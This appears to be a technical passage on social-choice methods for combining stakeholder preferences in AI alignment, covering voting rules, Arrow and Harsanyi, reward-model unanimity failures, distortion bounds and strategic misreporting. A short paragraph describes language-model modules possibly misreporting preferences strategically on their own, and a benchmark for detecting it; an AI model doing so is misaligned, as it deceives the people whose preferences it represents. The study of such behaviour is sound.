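The proportional veto core is a fairness standard that does use weights. Roughly, a coalition with x% of the weight can veto x% of the policies. More exactly, the coalition blocks a policy if all its members prefer every policy in some set that fills more than (100 − x)% of the polytope to that policy. The core contains the policies that no coalition can block. To find one, the algorithm lets n equal voters take turns removing the part of the polytope they like least, up to about 1/n of the original volume each, which always leaves a small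 part remaining.

In the worked example, whichever of the four answers the assistant always gives, a single group can block it. Clinicians, with 35% of the weight, can block an answer if they prefer 65% of lotteries to it, and they prefer every other lottery to P. Carers, whose threshold is 80%, block Q because they prefer 93% of lotteries to it. Patients block R and S. No coalition can block the max-quantile lottery, so mixing answers does better by this standard here. However, a group with 1% of the weight could block only a policy that it considers worse than 99% of the alternatives.

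Finding the plurality winner is trivial on a short list but very hard when the options are policies. The winner is the policy that is perfect for the largest number of voters. Alamdari and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a count within a factor of roughly √n of the best, unless P = NP. The problem can be drawn as a network in which each point is a voter and each link is a state where its two voters want opposite actions. No policy is perfect for two linked voters, so finding the plurality winner means finding the largest set of points with no links between them, which is a well-known hard problem.

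The difficulty comes from the number of voters, so it matters little with three group modules. Developers can check each of the seven possible coalitions with a linear program. The better reason to avoid plurality is that it can ignore almost everyone's preferences, as it did in the experiments.

### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who watches five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, risky or having an incident, which gives 243 possible states. The inspector can visit at most one warehouse at a time, and a visit returns it to normal. Without a visit, a warehouse gets worse with a probability of between 50% and 80% at each step. Each simulated stakeholder cares about incidents at certain warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each stakeholder's penalties by a random factor.

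The table gives averages over ten random versions. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 meaning that everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the stakeholders' results. Both measures use results rescaled so that each stakeholder's worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1.

| Rule | Gini, 5 symmetric stakeholders | Nash welfare, same 5 | Gini, 10 stakeholders | Nash welfare, same 10 |
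|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian (maxmin) | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda by volume | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

With five stakeholders who each cared about a different warehouse, max-quantile treated them almost equally, while the utilitarian rule nearly ignored one of them. With ten stakeholders who cared about random sets of warehouses, Borda produced slightly higher Nash welfare, but max-quantile treated the stakeholders more equally.

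The utilitarian and egalitarian rules were bound to score worse in this comparison, because they worked with the randomly stretched penalties while the table measures fairness after removing the stretching. A fairer test would have included an egalitarian rule applied to the 0-to-1 scale, which is much simpler to compute than volumes. The experiment shows that arbitrary scales can ruin the results of a rule that depends on them, but it doesn't show that volume is the best remedy.

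### Whether volume is a meaningful measure

A policy's rank depends on how developers describe the options. Suppose they list the referral twice, in different words, and every group scores both versions the same. Policies that often refer the user now fill more of the polytope, so clinicians rank other policies lower. The max-quantile lottery, which never chose S before, now chooses it 20% of the time, Q 53%, and R 27%. Near-copies can therefore affect this method much as they affect a Borda vote.

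A policy's rank also depends on how many situations the policy covers. In the worked example, which has a single question, a policy that gives patients an average score of 5.4 beats 60% of all policies. If there were 100 equally common questions with the same scores, the same 5.4 would beat about 99%, because good and bad choices cancel out and most random policies average close to 5. A policy could therefore be in every group's top 1% and still score only slightly better for each group than a typical random policy.

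Comparisons between groups are more robust than the percentages themselves. When there are many separate questions, a group's average reward varies across random policies in roughly a bell curve. Equalising ranks then amounts to giving every group the same number of standard deviations above its own average. This is a reasonable convention when nobody knows how to compare the groups' scores, but it has the same limits as other ways of normalising them. Developers should get the groups to agree on the states and actions before calculating any ranks.

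### Policies that write text

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, also treat text generation as a Markov decision process, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Each person is represented by a language model prompted with their opinion, and a token's reward for each person depends on the probability that person's model assigns to it.

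They choose a lottery over complete statements that maximises Nash welfare, the product of people's expected rewards. They prove that no coalition could do better for its members using only its proportional share of the probability. But with B options per token and L tokens, there are about B^L statements, so even two options per token over 100 tokens give about 10³⁰. Their test of this guarantee used texts of four tokens with three options per token. Grouping tokens into larger blocks makes the problem smaller, but they prove that the loss in Nash welfare can then be arbitrarily large.

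To generate a single statement, Blair and Larson search for text to which the least satisfied person's model assigns a high probability. They measure this with perplexity, which is lower for more probable text. On three issues from the Habermas Machine data, beam search, which keeps the few best partial texts at each step, reached an average worst-case perplexity of 2.87, compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary samples and 15.69 for the original Habermas Machine statements. These results are weak evidence about whether people would prefer the new statements, because the search optimised the same measure that the test used and a different model had written the Habermas Machine statements. Blair and Larson found a fairly weak correlation between likelihood and the ratings of 42 real people, and they advise against treating the output as a binding decision.

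Volume-based ranking is further from practical use at this level, since Alamdari and colleagues say it needs better algorithms to handle more than thousands of states and actions. It could more realistically be used one level up. Developers could define a few dozen situations and a handful of response types, such as P, Q, R and S, then use the groups' modules to choose a policy that assigns a response type to each situation. The language model would then write a reply of the chosen type. The groups could inspect the whole policy, but someone would have to match each conversation to the right situation.

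### Groups that weigh the future differently

Groups may also differ in how much weight they give to the future. Patients may care most about sleeping well this week, while clinicians think about the next ten years. A discount factor expresses this difference by multiplying a reward's value once for each step of delay.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example with two objectives. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Always playing has a total value of 1.00, always working 3.00, and playing once before working forever 3.20. The best of these plans is therefore to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the same calculation gives the same answer, so an agent that keeps recalculating plays forever, which is the worst of the three. Pitis proves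 that if discount factors can differ, no combined reward based only on the current state and action can meet some basic consistency conditions, so the system has to remember what has already happened.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that memory can also make the calculation easier. In its example, Alice and Bob each earn $3 million a year from a hotel. Each can pay $1 million once to earn $6 million a year from then on. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their combined value is $13.0 million if they invest immediately, $13.5 million if they never invest, and $14.1 million if they wait two years. A policy without memory can randomise between waiting and investing, but this gets only $13.7 million. Finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard in general, but an efficient algorithm can find the best policy that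 counts steps if the discount factors aren't too close together.

The system also has to stick to the plan, because if it recalculated every year, it would always wait two more years. In the original plan, Bob's interests count for less and less compared with Alice's, because he discounts later years more steeply. Groups with equal weights today can therefore have very unequal influence over what happens in ten years.

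### Groups that disagree about facts

Weights can also shift when groups make different predictions. Critch (2017) first derived this result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates it with a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each gets 20 if their robot always halves the cake, but expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 if it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green.

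No fixed weights can achieve this. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. If it is higher or lower, one person gets everything, and at the boundaries one of them still expects no more than 20. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one person expect more without making another expect less. When beliefs differ, achieving this generally means letting the weights depend on what happens:

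new weight of group i ∝ initial weight × probability that group i gave to the events observed

The system also has to use each group's own beliefs when it estimates how well an action serves that group. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, and one gives an event a probability of 80% while the other gives it 20%. If the event happens, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If it happens again and the groups had given it the same probabilities as before, the weights become 0.94 and 0.06. Groups with identical beliefs always keep their initial weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

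In the worked example, suppose patients put the chance of a relapse after stopping the medicine at 20%, clinicians at 60% and carers at 40%. If a relapse occurs, patients' weight falls from 45% to 24%, clinicians' rises from 35% to 55% and carers' rises from 20% to 21%. With the same scores as before, the utilitarian choice moves from P to Q. If there is no relapse, patients' weight rises to 58%.

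Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested this on a simulated frozen lake. The first principal (a person the agent acts for) wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed its moves always succeeded. The second wanted it to reach another goal and believed moves failed 20% of the time. When moves did always succeed, the agent set off towards the second goal but turned towards the first after eight moves. By then the second principal's weight relative to the first had fallen to 0.8⁸, or 17%, of its starting value. When moves could fail, a single failure reduced the first principal's weight to zero, because that principal had considered failure impossible.

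### Whether better predictions should bring more influence

The main argument for shifting weights is that every group, judging by its own beliefs, prefers the arrangement when it signs up. Critch and Russell hope that this would make shared AI systems more attractive to companies or countries that might otherwise race to build their own. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), one referee of the paper by Desai and colleagues added that groups would have a reason to provide accurate models of the world.

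But Alice and Bob can't both be 90% likely to win, so their shared enthusiasm for the cake bet depends on a mistake. Whatever the colour, the bet gives one of them 30 and the other nothing, while halving the cake gives them 40 in total. Pitis similarly objects that the bargain is socially suboptimal when the agent has better information than the people it serves, and suggests working towards shared probabilities instead.

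Another referee doubted that people would accept an efficient but unfair result, or could state their beliefs precisely enough. Desai and colleagues also acknowledge that parties may be tempted to withdraw when their expected reward falls sharply, as the second principal's did in the frozen-lake test once the agent changed direction.

For a medical assistant, the case against shifting weight toward the groups that predict better seems stronger. Carers may be poor at predicting relapses because they see few patients, but they still have to deal with the consequences of a bad answer. One surprising event is also weak evidence about who understands the medicine. Developers can use the groups' track records to improve the system's forecasts while keeping the weights on their preferences fixed. Two companies that share a system and understand the risk might reasonably choose to bet influence on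 their forecasts. They should write the bet into the aggregation rule and set a minimum weight for each company, so that neither permanently loses its influence because of one event it thought impossible.

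## What a combination can guarantee, given the feedback

Every rule so far has a fault. Copies of an answer can change the result of a Borda vote, the maxmin rule ignores group weights, and the maximal lottery never selects the referral that clinicians want. A better rule would fix some of these faults, but no rule can avoid those that follow from what developers require of it or from what the feedback leaves out.

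### What Arrow's theorem forbids

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a procedure that turns people's rankings into one collective ranking and meets five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people hold.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one answer to another, so does the collective ranking (unanimity).
- The collective order of two answers depends only on how each person orders those two (independence).
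- No one person's strict preferences always prevail (no dictator).

Arrow proved that with three or more answers, no procedure meets all five.

The worked example contains the main step of the proof. Leaving S aside, patients rank the answers P, Q, R, clinicians Q, R, P, and carers R, P, Q. Suppose the procedure follows patients and clinicians whenever they agree. (If it doesn't, a similar argument gives that power to carers alone.) Both prefer Q to R, so Q goes above R. If Q also goes above P, clinicians have prevailed against both other groups. If it doesn't, P is at least level with Q and therefore above R, so patients have prevailed against both other groups. By independence, the group that prevailed will do so on that pair whenever both other groups oppose it. A second step uses unanimity to extend this power to every pair, which makes the group a dictator.

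The theorem applies to a system that receives only rankings and must produce a ranking. Idealised pooled training is such a system, and it violates independence because it ranks by Borda score. The theorem doesn't strictly cover a single vote on one list of answers, which needs only a winner. The difficulty returns when choices from different lists must be consistent with each other. With the majority cycle, for example, P wins if R is missing and Q wins if P is missing.

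### Four ways out

Using scores is the most useful way to avoid Arrow's result. The weighted average satisfies unanimity and independence without a dictator, because it orders P and Q using only the groups' scores for P and Q. But a point has to mean the same for every group. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds for scores if stretching or shifting one group's scale must leave the final ranking unchanged. In the earlier examples, stretching every group's scores to run from 0 to 10 and ranking policies by volume both remove the need to compare units, which is why both methods depend on which other options are available.

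Using a lottery means giving up the ranking. The maximal lottery picks P 60% of the time, Q 10% and R 30%. It keeps a little independence, because removing S, which it never picks, changes nothing, although removing R makes it pick P every time. However, two patients with the same question can get different advice.

The theorem also requires the procedure to handle every possible set of rankings. Majority cycles can't occur in the special case mentioned earlier, where answers differ only in how cautious they are. If P is the least cautious answer and S the most, clinicians might rank the answers S, R, Q, P and carers R, Q, P, S. If patients' ranking stays the same, the majorities produce the order R, Q, P, S, and R beats each rival with at least 55%. But the real clinicians prefer Q to R, and a developer can't dictate their preferences.

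The last option is to keep the rankings and drop independence, as Borda, Ranked Pairs and most other voting rules do. The drawback is that whoever writes the list of candidates can then influence the result.

Arrow's theorem proves that any ranking-based procedure will break one of the conditions for some set of preferences, but that set may never arise. An and Du make a similar point about classical results in general, which usually concern the worst case and ignore how often it occurs. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that AI can't be aligned with groups that disagree, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism also don't need a collective ranking. Choosing one action for everybody is harder, but Arrow's theorem doesn't apply there either if developers collect comparable scores.

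### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 starts from scores, and its conclusion is more positive. It has three premises:

1. Each group judges uncertain prospects by expected utility, meaning the average of its utilities weighted by their probabilities.
2. The system also maximises the expected value of some utility function, using the same probabilities as the groups.
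3. The system respects unanimity. If every group is indifferent between two prospects, so is the system, and if every group prefers one, so does the system.

It follows that the system's utility function is a weighted sum of the groups' utilities, plus a constant, with no negative weights.

To see why, we can describe each prospect by the expected utility it gives each group. Under the third premise, two prospects with the same description have the same value to the system. Under the second, the value of a lottery between two prospects is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities. Only a weighted sum of the groups' expected utilities, plus a constant, meets this condition for every lottery. A negative weight would sometimes make the system reject what every group prefers.

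The theorem requires the same weights for every decision but doesn't specify them. This is barely a restriction on a single question, since even the maxmin lottery is a utilitarian choice under suitable weights, as shown earlier. But the maxmin rule would generally correspond to different weights on different questions, which the theorem rules out.

### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned the second premise. Suppose one donated kidney would suit two patients equally well. Whoever gets it has a utility of 10 and the other has 0. With equal weights, giving it to the first patient scores 5, and so does giving it to the second or flipping a coin. Diamond thought the coin was better, because it gives both patients a chance. But a system that maximises expected utility can't strictly prefer the coin to both outcomes, because the coin's value is halfway between theirs.

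One reply is that the weighted sum allows the coin flip, because all three options tie. A hospital could then flip a coin for some other reason, such as preventing favouritism. This reply works only for exact ties. If the first patient would benefit by 10.1, the weighted sum ranks choosing that patient above flipping the coin.

Another reply is that losing a fair draw is a different outcome from never having had a chance. If the loser of a fair draw has a utility of 1 instead of 0, the coin scores 5.5 and wins. This saves the theorem, but an answer's score then depends on how the system chose it, and a module that scores only the text can't take that into account.

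A third reply, about consistency, is that a system that prefers a coin flip to giving the kidney outright has the same reason to flip again once the coin has picked the first patient. To stop, it has to remember that both patients have had their chance. Defenders of the coin flip see nothing wrong with relying on this memory, and people who draw lots do it easily. A chatbot that treats each conversation separately would need its developers to settle the lottery in advance.

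Designers who reject a weighted sum must give up at least one assumption of Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose two groups score three answers (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). A maxmin rule applied to each answer picks the third, although both groups would expect 5 from a coin flip between the first two, so the rule violates unanimity. A maxmin rule applied to each group's average score picks the coin flip, but violates expected utility instead. Shifting weight towards the groups with better predictions drops the assumption of shared probabilities.

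Picking a group at random and giving its favourite answer also violates unanimity, because all three groups in the worked example would do better on average under the maxmin lottery.

### When training overrules everyone

Arrow and Harsanyi both treat unanimity as a minimal requirement: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the combined ranking should too. Pooled training meets this requirement when every answer can have any score, because the answer everyone prefers also has the higher Borda score. It can fail to do so when all answers share one set of parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features, and for most standard training losses, including Bradley–Terry.

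The failure can occur with only four answers and two features. Suppose 80% of annotators give directness a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 3, while the other 20% care only about avoiding directness. The table gives each answer's features relative to answer C. The last column shows the linear reward that minimizes Bradley–Terry loss when every annotator compares every pair.

| Answer | Directness | Clarity | Score, 80% group | Score, 20% group | Fitted reward |
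|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 170 | −20 | 1.60 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 160 | −10 | 1.16 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.07 |

Every annotator prefers D to C, yet the model ranks C above D. It could have ranked them correctly, since the majority's own weights do, but getting this one close pair wrong gives a lower loss. The fitted weights are about 0.044 for directness and 0.014 for clarity, and D overtakes C only if the clarity weight is more than twice the directness weight. Raising the clarity weight that far would make the model predict that 99% of people prefer B to C, when 80% do. Lowering the directness weight instead would make it predict a near-even split between A and B, when 80% prefer A.

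Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. Disagreement between annotators penalises large reward gaps, so the model has a limited amount of weight to distribute among features. Comparisons that are common, or between very different answers, have the most influence on how that weight is distributed. The comparison between C and D has little influence because they are nearly alike.

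A more flexible model doesn't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width, if the network's parameters are bounded. But their counterexamples need more answers as the model grows. The counterexample for a polynomial of degree d needs d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is four for a linear reward and 112 for degree ten.

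How often this happens in practice is less clear. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) fitted linear rewards to the Habermas Machine data, in which groups of five people ranked four statements. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the pairs on which all five agreed and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their method, which directly penalises such reversals, reduced these rates to 0.4% and 1.7%. They counted reversals in the rankings they had used for fitting, so the gain on new statements could be smaller.

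### Whether separate modules avoid the failure

Separate modules avoid this problem in the example. Each group is consistent and a linear reward can represent its ranking, so no disagreement limits the weights of a module trained on that group alone. Both modules rank D above C, so any combination that respects unanimity does too. This is an advantage of modular designs, especially when there are few modules. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that many annotators rarely agree unanimously on anything, while a handful of voters may do so often.

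The protection isn't complete, though. Hollender and Kraiczy also give an example with a single annotator and a reward model whose weights have a fixed total size. Nearly all the weight goes to separating two very different answers, and the model ranks two similar answers in the wrong order. Developers often penalise large parameters, which has a similar effect. Disagreement within a group can also limit its module, just as disagreement between groups limits a pooled model. If every module makes the same mistake, combining them won't correct it.

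Changing the aggregation rule can help. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that builds a ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the answers that a linear reward can place there without overruling a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most head-to-head majority wins. The rule assumes that a linear reward can represent each person's ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy instead change the data. They show that, under some further assumptions, ordinary training of a linear reward respects unanimity if the feature differences between compared answers are all the same size and spread evenly across all directions. Real data won't look like that, but developers could add comparisons between similar answers or give them more weight.

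### What comparisons can't reveal

Even a model that fits the comparisons perfectly may lack information that a rule needs. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer that is worth 2 to everybody and another that is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the Nash and maxmin rules both rank the first answer higher. When people compare the two answers, half favor one and half favor the other by the same amount, so the result is 50–50. The result would be the same if the answers' values were swapped, so the data can't show which answer an egalitarian rule should choose.

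Comparisons don't determine the average either. Suppose people choose with Bradley–Terry noise, and 10% of them prefer y to z by 4 points while the other 90% prefer z by 0.215. Then y wins half of the comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent, even though y is better on average by about 0.2 points. The 10% already choose y 98% of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change y's share of wins.

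Group labels solve part of this problem. If the 10% have their own module, its Bradley–Terry fit recovers their 4-point gap, provided they agree with each other and their noise follows the model. The fit still measures intensity only relative to that noise. If clinicians choose more consistently than carers because they are used to judging medical text, their module will make them appear to care more. If a group's choices contain no noise, as in the worked example, comparisons reveal its ranking but not the intensity of its preferences.

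### How much average utility is at stake

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much this missing information can cost. They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that the chance of someone preferring y to z is

σ(η × [u(y) − u(z)])

where η is the sharpness of choices. With η = 5, a person picks the better answer 73% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and over 99% of the time when it is 1. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average that the method does achieve, for the population where this ratio is worst.

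If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

k = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is about η/2 when choices are sharp. The proof hides one good answer among many. With η = 5, let 2.5% of people value that answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everybody else values it at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every pair of answers then splits 50–50, so no method can tell which answer is special, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

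Nash learning, which trains towards the maximal lottery, achieves this limit exactly. The argument replaces the curved σ with straight lines. For any two answers,

p(y, z) − ½ ≤ (η/4) × average utility of y − (σ(η) − ½) × average utility of z

The first coefficient is the curve's steepest slope, and the second is its average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1. The same inequality holds for policies. If y is the Nash policy and z is the policy with the highest average utility, the left side is at least zero, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every rival. The highest average utility is therefore at most (η/4) / (σ(η) − ½) times the Nash policy's, and this ratio equals k.

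Gölz and colleagues use the straight lines twice in the corresponding proof for pooled reward learning, so their upper limit on its distortion is k², which grows with η². They also show that the distortion can be as high as about η when η is large. A newer proof in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowers the upper limit to 2k, or about η, but in a slightly less general model.

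| Sharpness η | Nash learning, the best possible (k) | Pooled learning, first upper limit (k²) | Pooled learning, newer upper limit (2k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 10.00 |

The newer limit is better only when η is above about 4. For sharp choices, pooled learning's guarantee is now about half as good as Nash learning's, a much smaller difference than the first limits suggested.

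These limits assume that training can move the policy anywhere. Gölz and colleagues show that when the policy has to stay close to the base policy, pooled learning's distortion can grow exponentially with η, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy within the same distance. In their example, most comparisons involve an answer that the base policy almost never gives. The reward model scores the other two answers mainly on how they do against that answer, and can then score the worse one higher. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues whose subtitle calls standard training "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", studies this mismatch between training data and base policy for a version of pooled learning that clips extreme rewards.

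These figures all describe the worst case. In the worked example, Q, the pooled winner, achieves 92% of the best possible average score, and the maximal lottery achieves 95%. Distortion also measures only the average, so low distortion does not protect clinicians, who do badly under the maximal lottery.

The guarantees also depend on noise. If people always choose the answer they prefer, η is effectively infinite and the limits above are uninformative. Classical guarantees for that case weaken as the number of answers grows. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) shows that if utilities are linear in an answer's features, the guarantees can depend on the number of features instead, so adding duplicates of an answer doesn't weaken them.

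### Asking each person a little more

Knowing which choices come from the same person would supply much of the missing information. Suppose a population splits 50–50 between two answers. If everyone is indifferent, two independent choices by one person will match half the time. If half the people prefer one answer by 3 points and the other half prefer the other answer by 3 points, with η = 1, the two choices will match 91% of the time. One choice per person can't distinguish these populations, however many people take part.

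Repeating a question doesn't work well with real people, who remember what they said, but different questions can serve the same purpose. An earlier example compared the actual groups with a second population that produces the same percentages for every pair of answers. Suppose each person compares Q with P and also Q with S. Among the actual groups, nobody picks Q both times. In the second population, 35% do. Asking each person to pick the best of P, Q and S also separates them:

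| Best of P, Q and S | P | Q | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual groups | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| Second population | 30% | 35% | 35% |

Halpern and colleagues report much more general results. In two recent papers that assume linear utilities, one with noisy choices and one without, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences are distributed across the population. A third paper reaches nearly the same conclusion for best-of-three questions. With that distribution, developers could apply any rule, including the Nash and maxmin rules, rather than only those that pairwise percentages can support.

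The extra questions help only if the method uses the links between them. Gölz and colleagues show that even with many comparisons per person, the limit k still applies to any rule that gives little or no probability to an answer that loses to every other answer. Borda and the maximal lottery are both such rules.

The identification results also depend on assumptions that developers can't fully check. The features have to capture what people care about, and the model of how people choose has to be right. If noise affects both of a person's choices in the same way, such as when the person is tired or always picks the first answer shown, the analysis will count it as a stable preference. Even knowing everyone's choices wouldn't establish that a point on one person's scale equals a point on another's.

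Collecting this information may cost very little, since datasets such as Community Alignment already record who made each choice.

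## When groups misreport their preferences

The results so far assume that each group reports its preferences honestly through its module. But a group that knows the rule can often get a better answer by misreporting, and modules make this easier because a small team may control what a whole group reports.

### A profitable lie under each rule

Each rule in this table gives some group in the worked example a reason to lie. The last column shows that group's true scores for the old and new winners.

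| Rule | Honest winner | False report | New winner | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | P | Clinicians report 0 for P and 10 for Q | Q | 1 → 7 |
| Nash | Q | Patients report 0 for Q and R | P | 6 → 10 |
| Maxmin | R | Patients report 1 for R | Q | 4 → 6 |
| Borda | Q | Patients rank Q last and split evenly over whether R or S comes second | P | 6 → 10 |
| Instant runoff | P | Clinicians rank R first | R | 1 → 4 |
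| Ranked Pairs | P | Clinicians rank R above Q | R | 1 → 4 |

Under the utilitarian rule, the clinicians' lie lowers P's average to 5.70 and raises Q's to 6.60, so Q wins. Q would win even if the clinicians misreported each score by only one point, giving P a 0 and Q an 8. Rescaling every group's scores to run from 0 to 10 doesn't help, because the false scores already span that range. Patients could respond by reporting 10 for P and 0 for everything else, which would make P win again. But if every group reports only 0s and 10s, the scores no longer show how strongly anyone feels, which was the reason for collecting them.

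The maxmin rule lets any group, even one with 1% of the weight, veto an answer by giving it a very low score. Patients could do even better than the table shows by reporting 0 for both Q and R, since P would then win with a lowest score of 1. If clinicians then reported 0 for P, all four answers would tie at 0.

Patients have to coordinate carefully for the Borda lie to work. If half of them put R second and half put S second, P wins by 1.75 to 1.725 for S. If they all put R second, R wins with 1.85, and if they all put S second, S wins with 1.95, although it is their true last choice. The lie works only if between about 45% and 77% of patients put R second. A module that has to submit a single ranking can't split second place this way, but one that submits comparisons can, by always choosing against Q and tossing a coin between R and S.

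In the last row, clinicians swap only their second and third choices. R then beats every other option head to head, so Schulze's rule and the maximal lottery also choose it.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that these weaknesses are almost unavoidable. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) states the theorem for rules that pick a single winner from rankings. If at least three answers can win and no voter always decides the result, a voter can gain by lying for some set of rankings. Gibbard's version also covers other kinds of ballot, including scores.

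The theorem doesn't show how often lying helps a voter. Mossel and colleagues study this for n people who vote independently, with rankings drawn from the same distribution. Chance differences in such a vote are typically about √n, so a coalition much smaller than √n can almost never change the result, while a much larger one can almost always elect any candidate it chooses. With 10,000 voters, √n is 100. An individual therefore has little reason to lie, and a coalition of several hundred people is hard to organise.

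A module removes the difficulty of coordinating a lie. If patients are 45% of 10,000 annotators, the Borda lie requires thousands of them to agree on a plan and divide the false rankings among themselves. If a patients' association writes the module's brief or chooses its training data, a few staff can tell the same lie in an afternoon. Developers of modular designs also tend to publish the modules and the rule for combining them, which helps a group calculate the best lie but also helps others notice when a module doesn't match what the group's members say.

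Modules that are language models might misreport without anyone telling them to. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) presents a benchmark for this, in which a program computes the result of every ballot the model could have cast to find any profitable lie. Developers could check real votes the same way, since four answers allow only 24 rankings. Score reports are harder to check because there are too many possible reports to list. An and Du warn that automated searches for profitable lies can miss the best one, so a rule may look safer than it is.

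### What honesty costs in training

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this for annotators whose rewards are weighted sums of an answer's features. It proves that two existing methods, one utilitarian and one based on the maxmin rule, are not strategyproof.

In their utilitarian example, one annotator values only the first of two features and another values only the second. Answer a has features (½, ½) and answer b has (¾, 0), so a has the higher total score, 1 to ¾. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature, b wins instead, which raises the first annotator's true score from ½ to ¾ and lowers the second's from ½ to 0. In a worse case, a single annotator pretends to care intensely about a feature nobody values, and training selects an answer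 that is worth almost nothing to anyone.

They also prove that if preferences can take any form, any strategyproof method for k equally weighted annotators sometimes achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. Suppose each annotator has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all share the same second choice, worth almost 1 to each and so almost k in total. By a version of the theorem that allows for chance, a strategyproof method can only mix procedures that follow one annotator's ranking with procedures that choose between two answers fixed in advance. The first kind picks a favourite worth about 1 in total, and the second will usually miss the shared second choice if there are many answers, so with ten annotators about 90% of the possible welfare is lost.

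### Medians

Better results are possible when preferences have a simpler structure. Suppose the groups are choosing only a level of caution from 0 to 10, and each prefers levels closer to its own ideal. Patients want 1, carers 5 and clinicians 9. The weighted average is 4.6, and clinicians could raise it to 4.95 by reporting 10. The weighted median is 5, and neither clinicians nor patients can bring it closer to their ideal by misreporting. Patients could change it only by reporting a level above 5, which would move it further from what they want.

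The median ignores how much the outer groups dislike the result. It also doesn't apply directly to the four answers in the worked example, because clinicians prefer Q to R even though R is more cautious.

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to training. They estimate each annotator's feature weights, take the median weight for each feature separately, and choose a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. They assume that the policy can set each feature independently, as high or low as it likes. Training then pushes each feature to one end of its range, and only the sign of the median weight determines which end. An annotator therefore gains nothing by exaggerating a weight, and reversing its sign can only push the feature toward the end the annotator doesn't want.

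With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), if the data cover the policies that a lie could produce. Leaving out that coverage and some logarithms, the welfare loss is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first term comes from the difference between a median and an average, and only adding annotators reduces it. The guarantee is therefore weak when the only voters are three group modules. The assumption about features is also hard to meet, since a medical assistant can't both give full instructions for stopping a medicine and refuse to give any.

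### Drawing a group at random

The lottery over groups' favourite answers is also strategyproof, provided the group weights are fixed in advance. A group's report matters only if the lottery selects that group, and an honest report then gets the group its favourite answer.

In the worked example, this method achieves an average score of 4.99, which is 82% of P's 6.05. It never picks the mediator's compromise (with scores of 8, 8 and 7) because no group ranks it first. When the compromise is on the list, the method therefore achieves only 64% of the best possible average.

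In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to total. It is greatest when a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak opposing one. They also estimate the welfare loss from real choices by fitting feature weights to each person and giving everyone an equal chance of being drawn. They measure welfare as the improvement over choosing between two options by coin toss.

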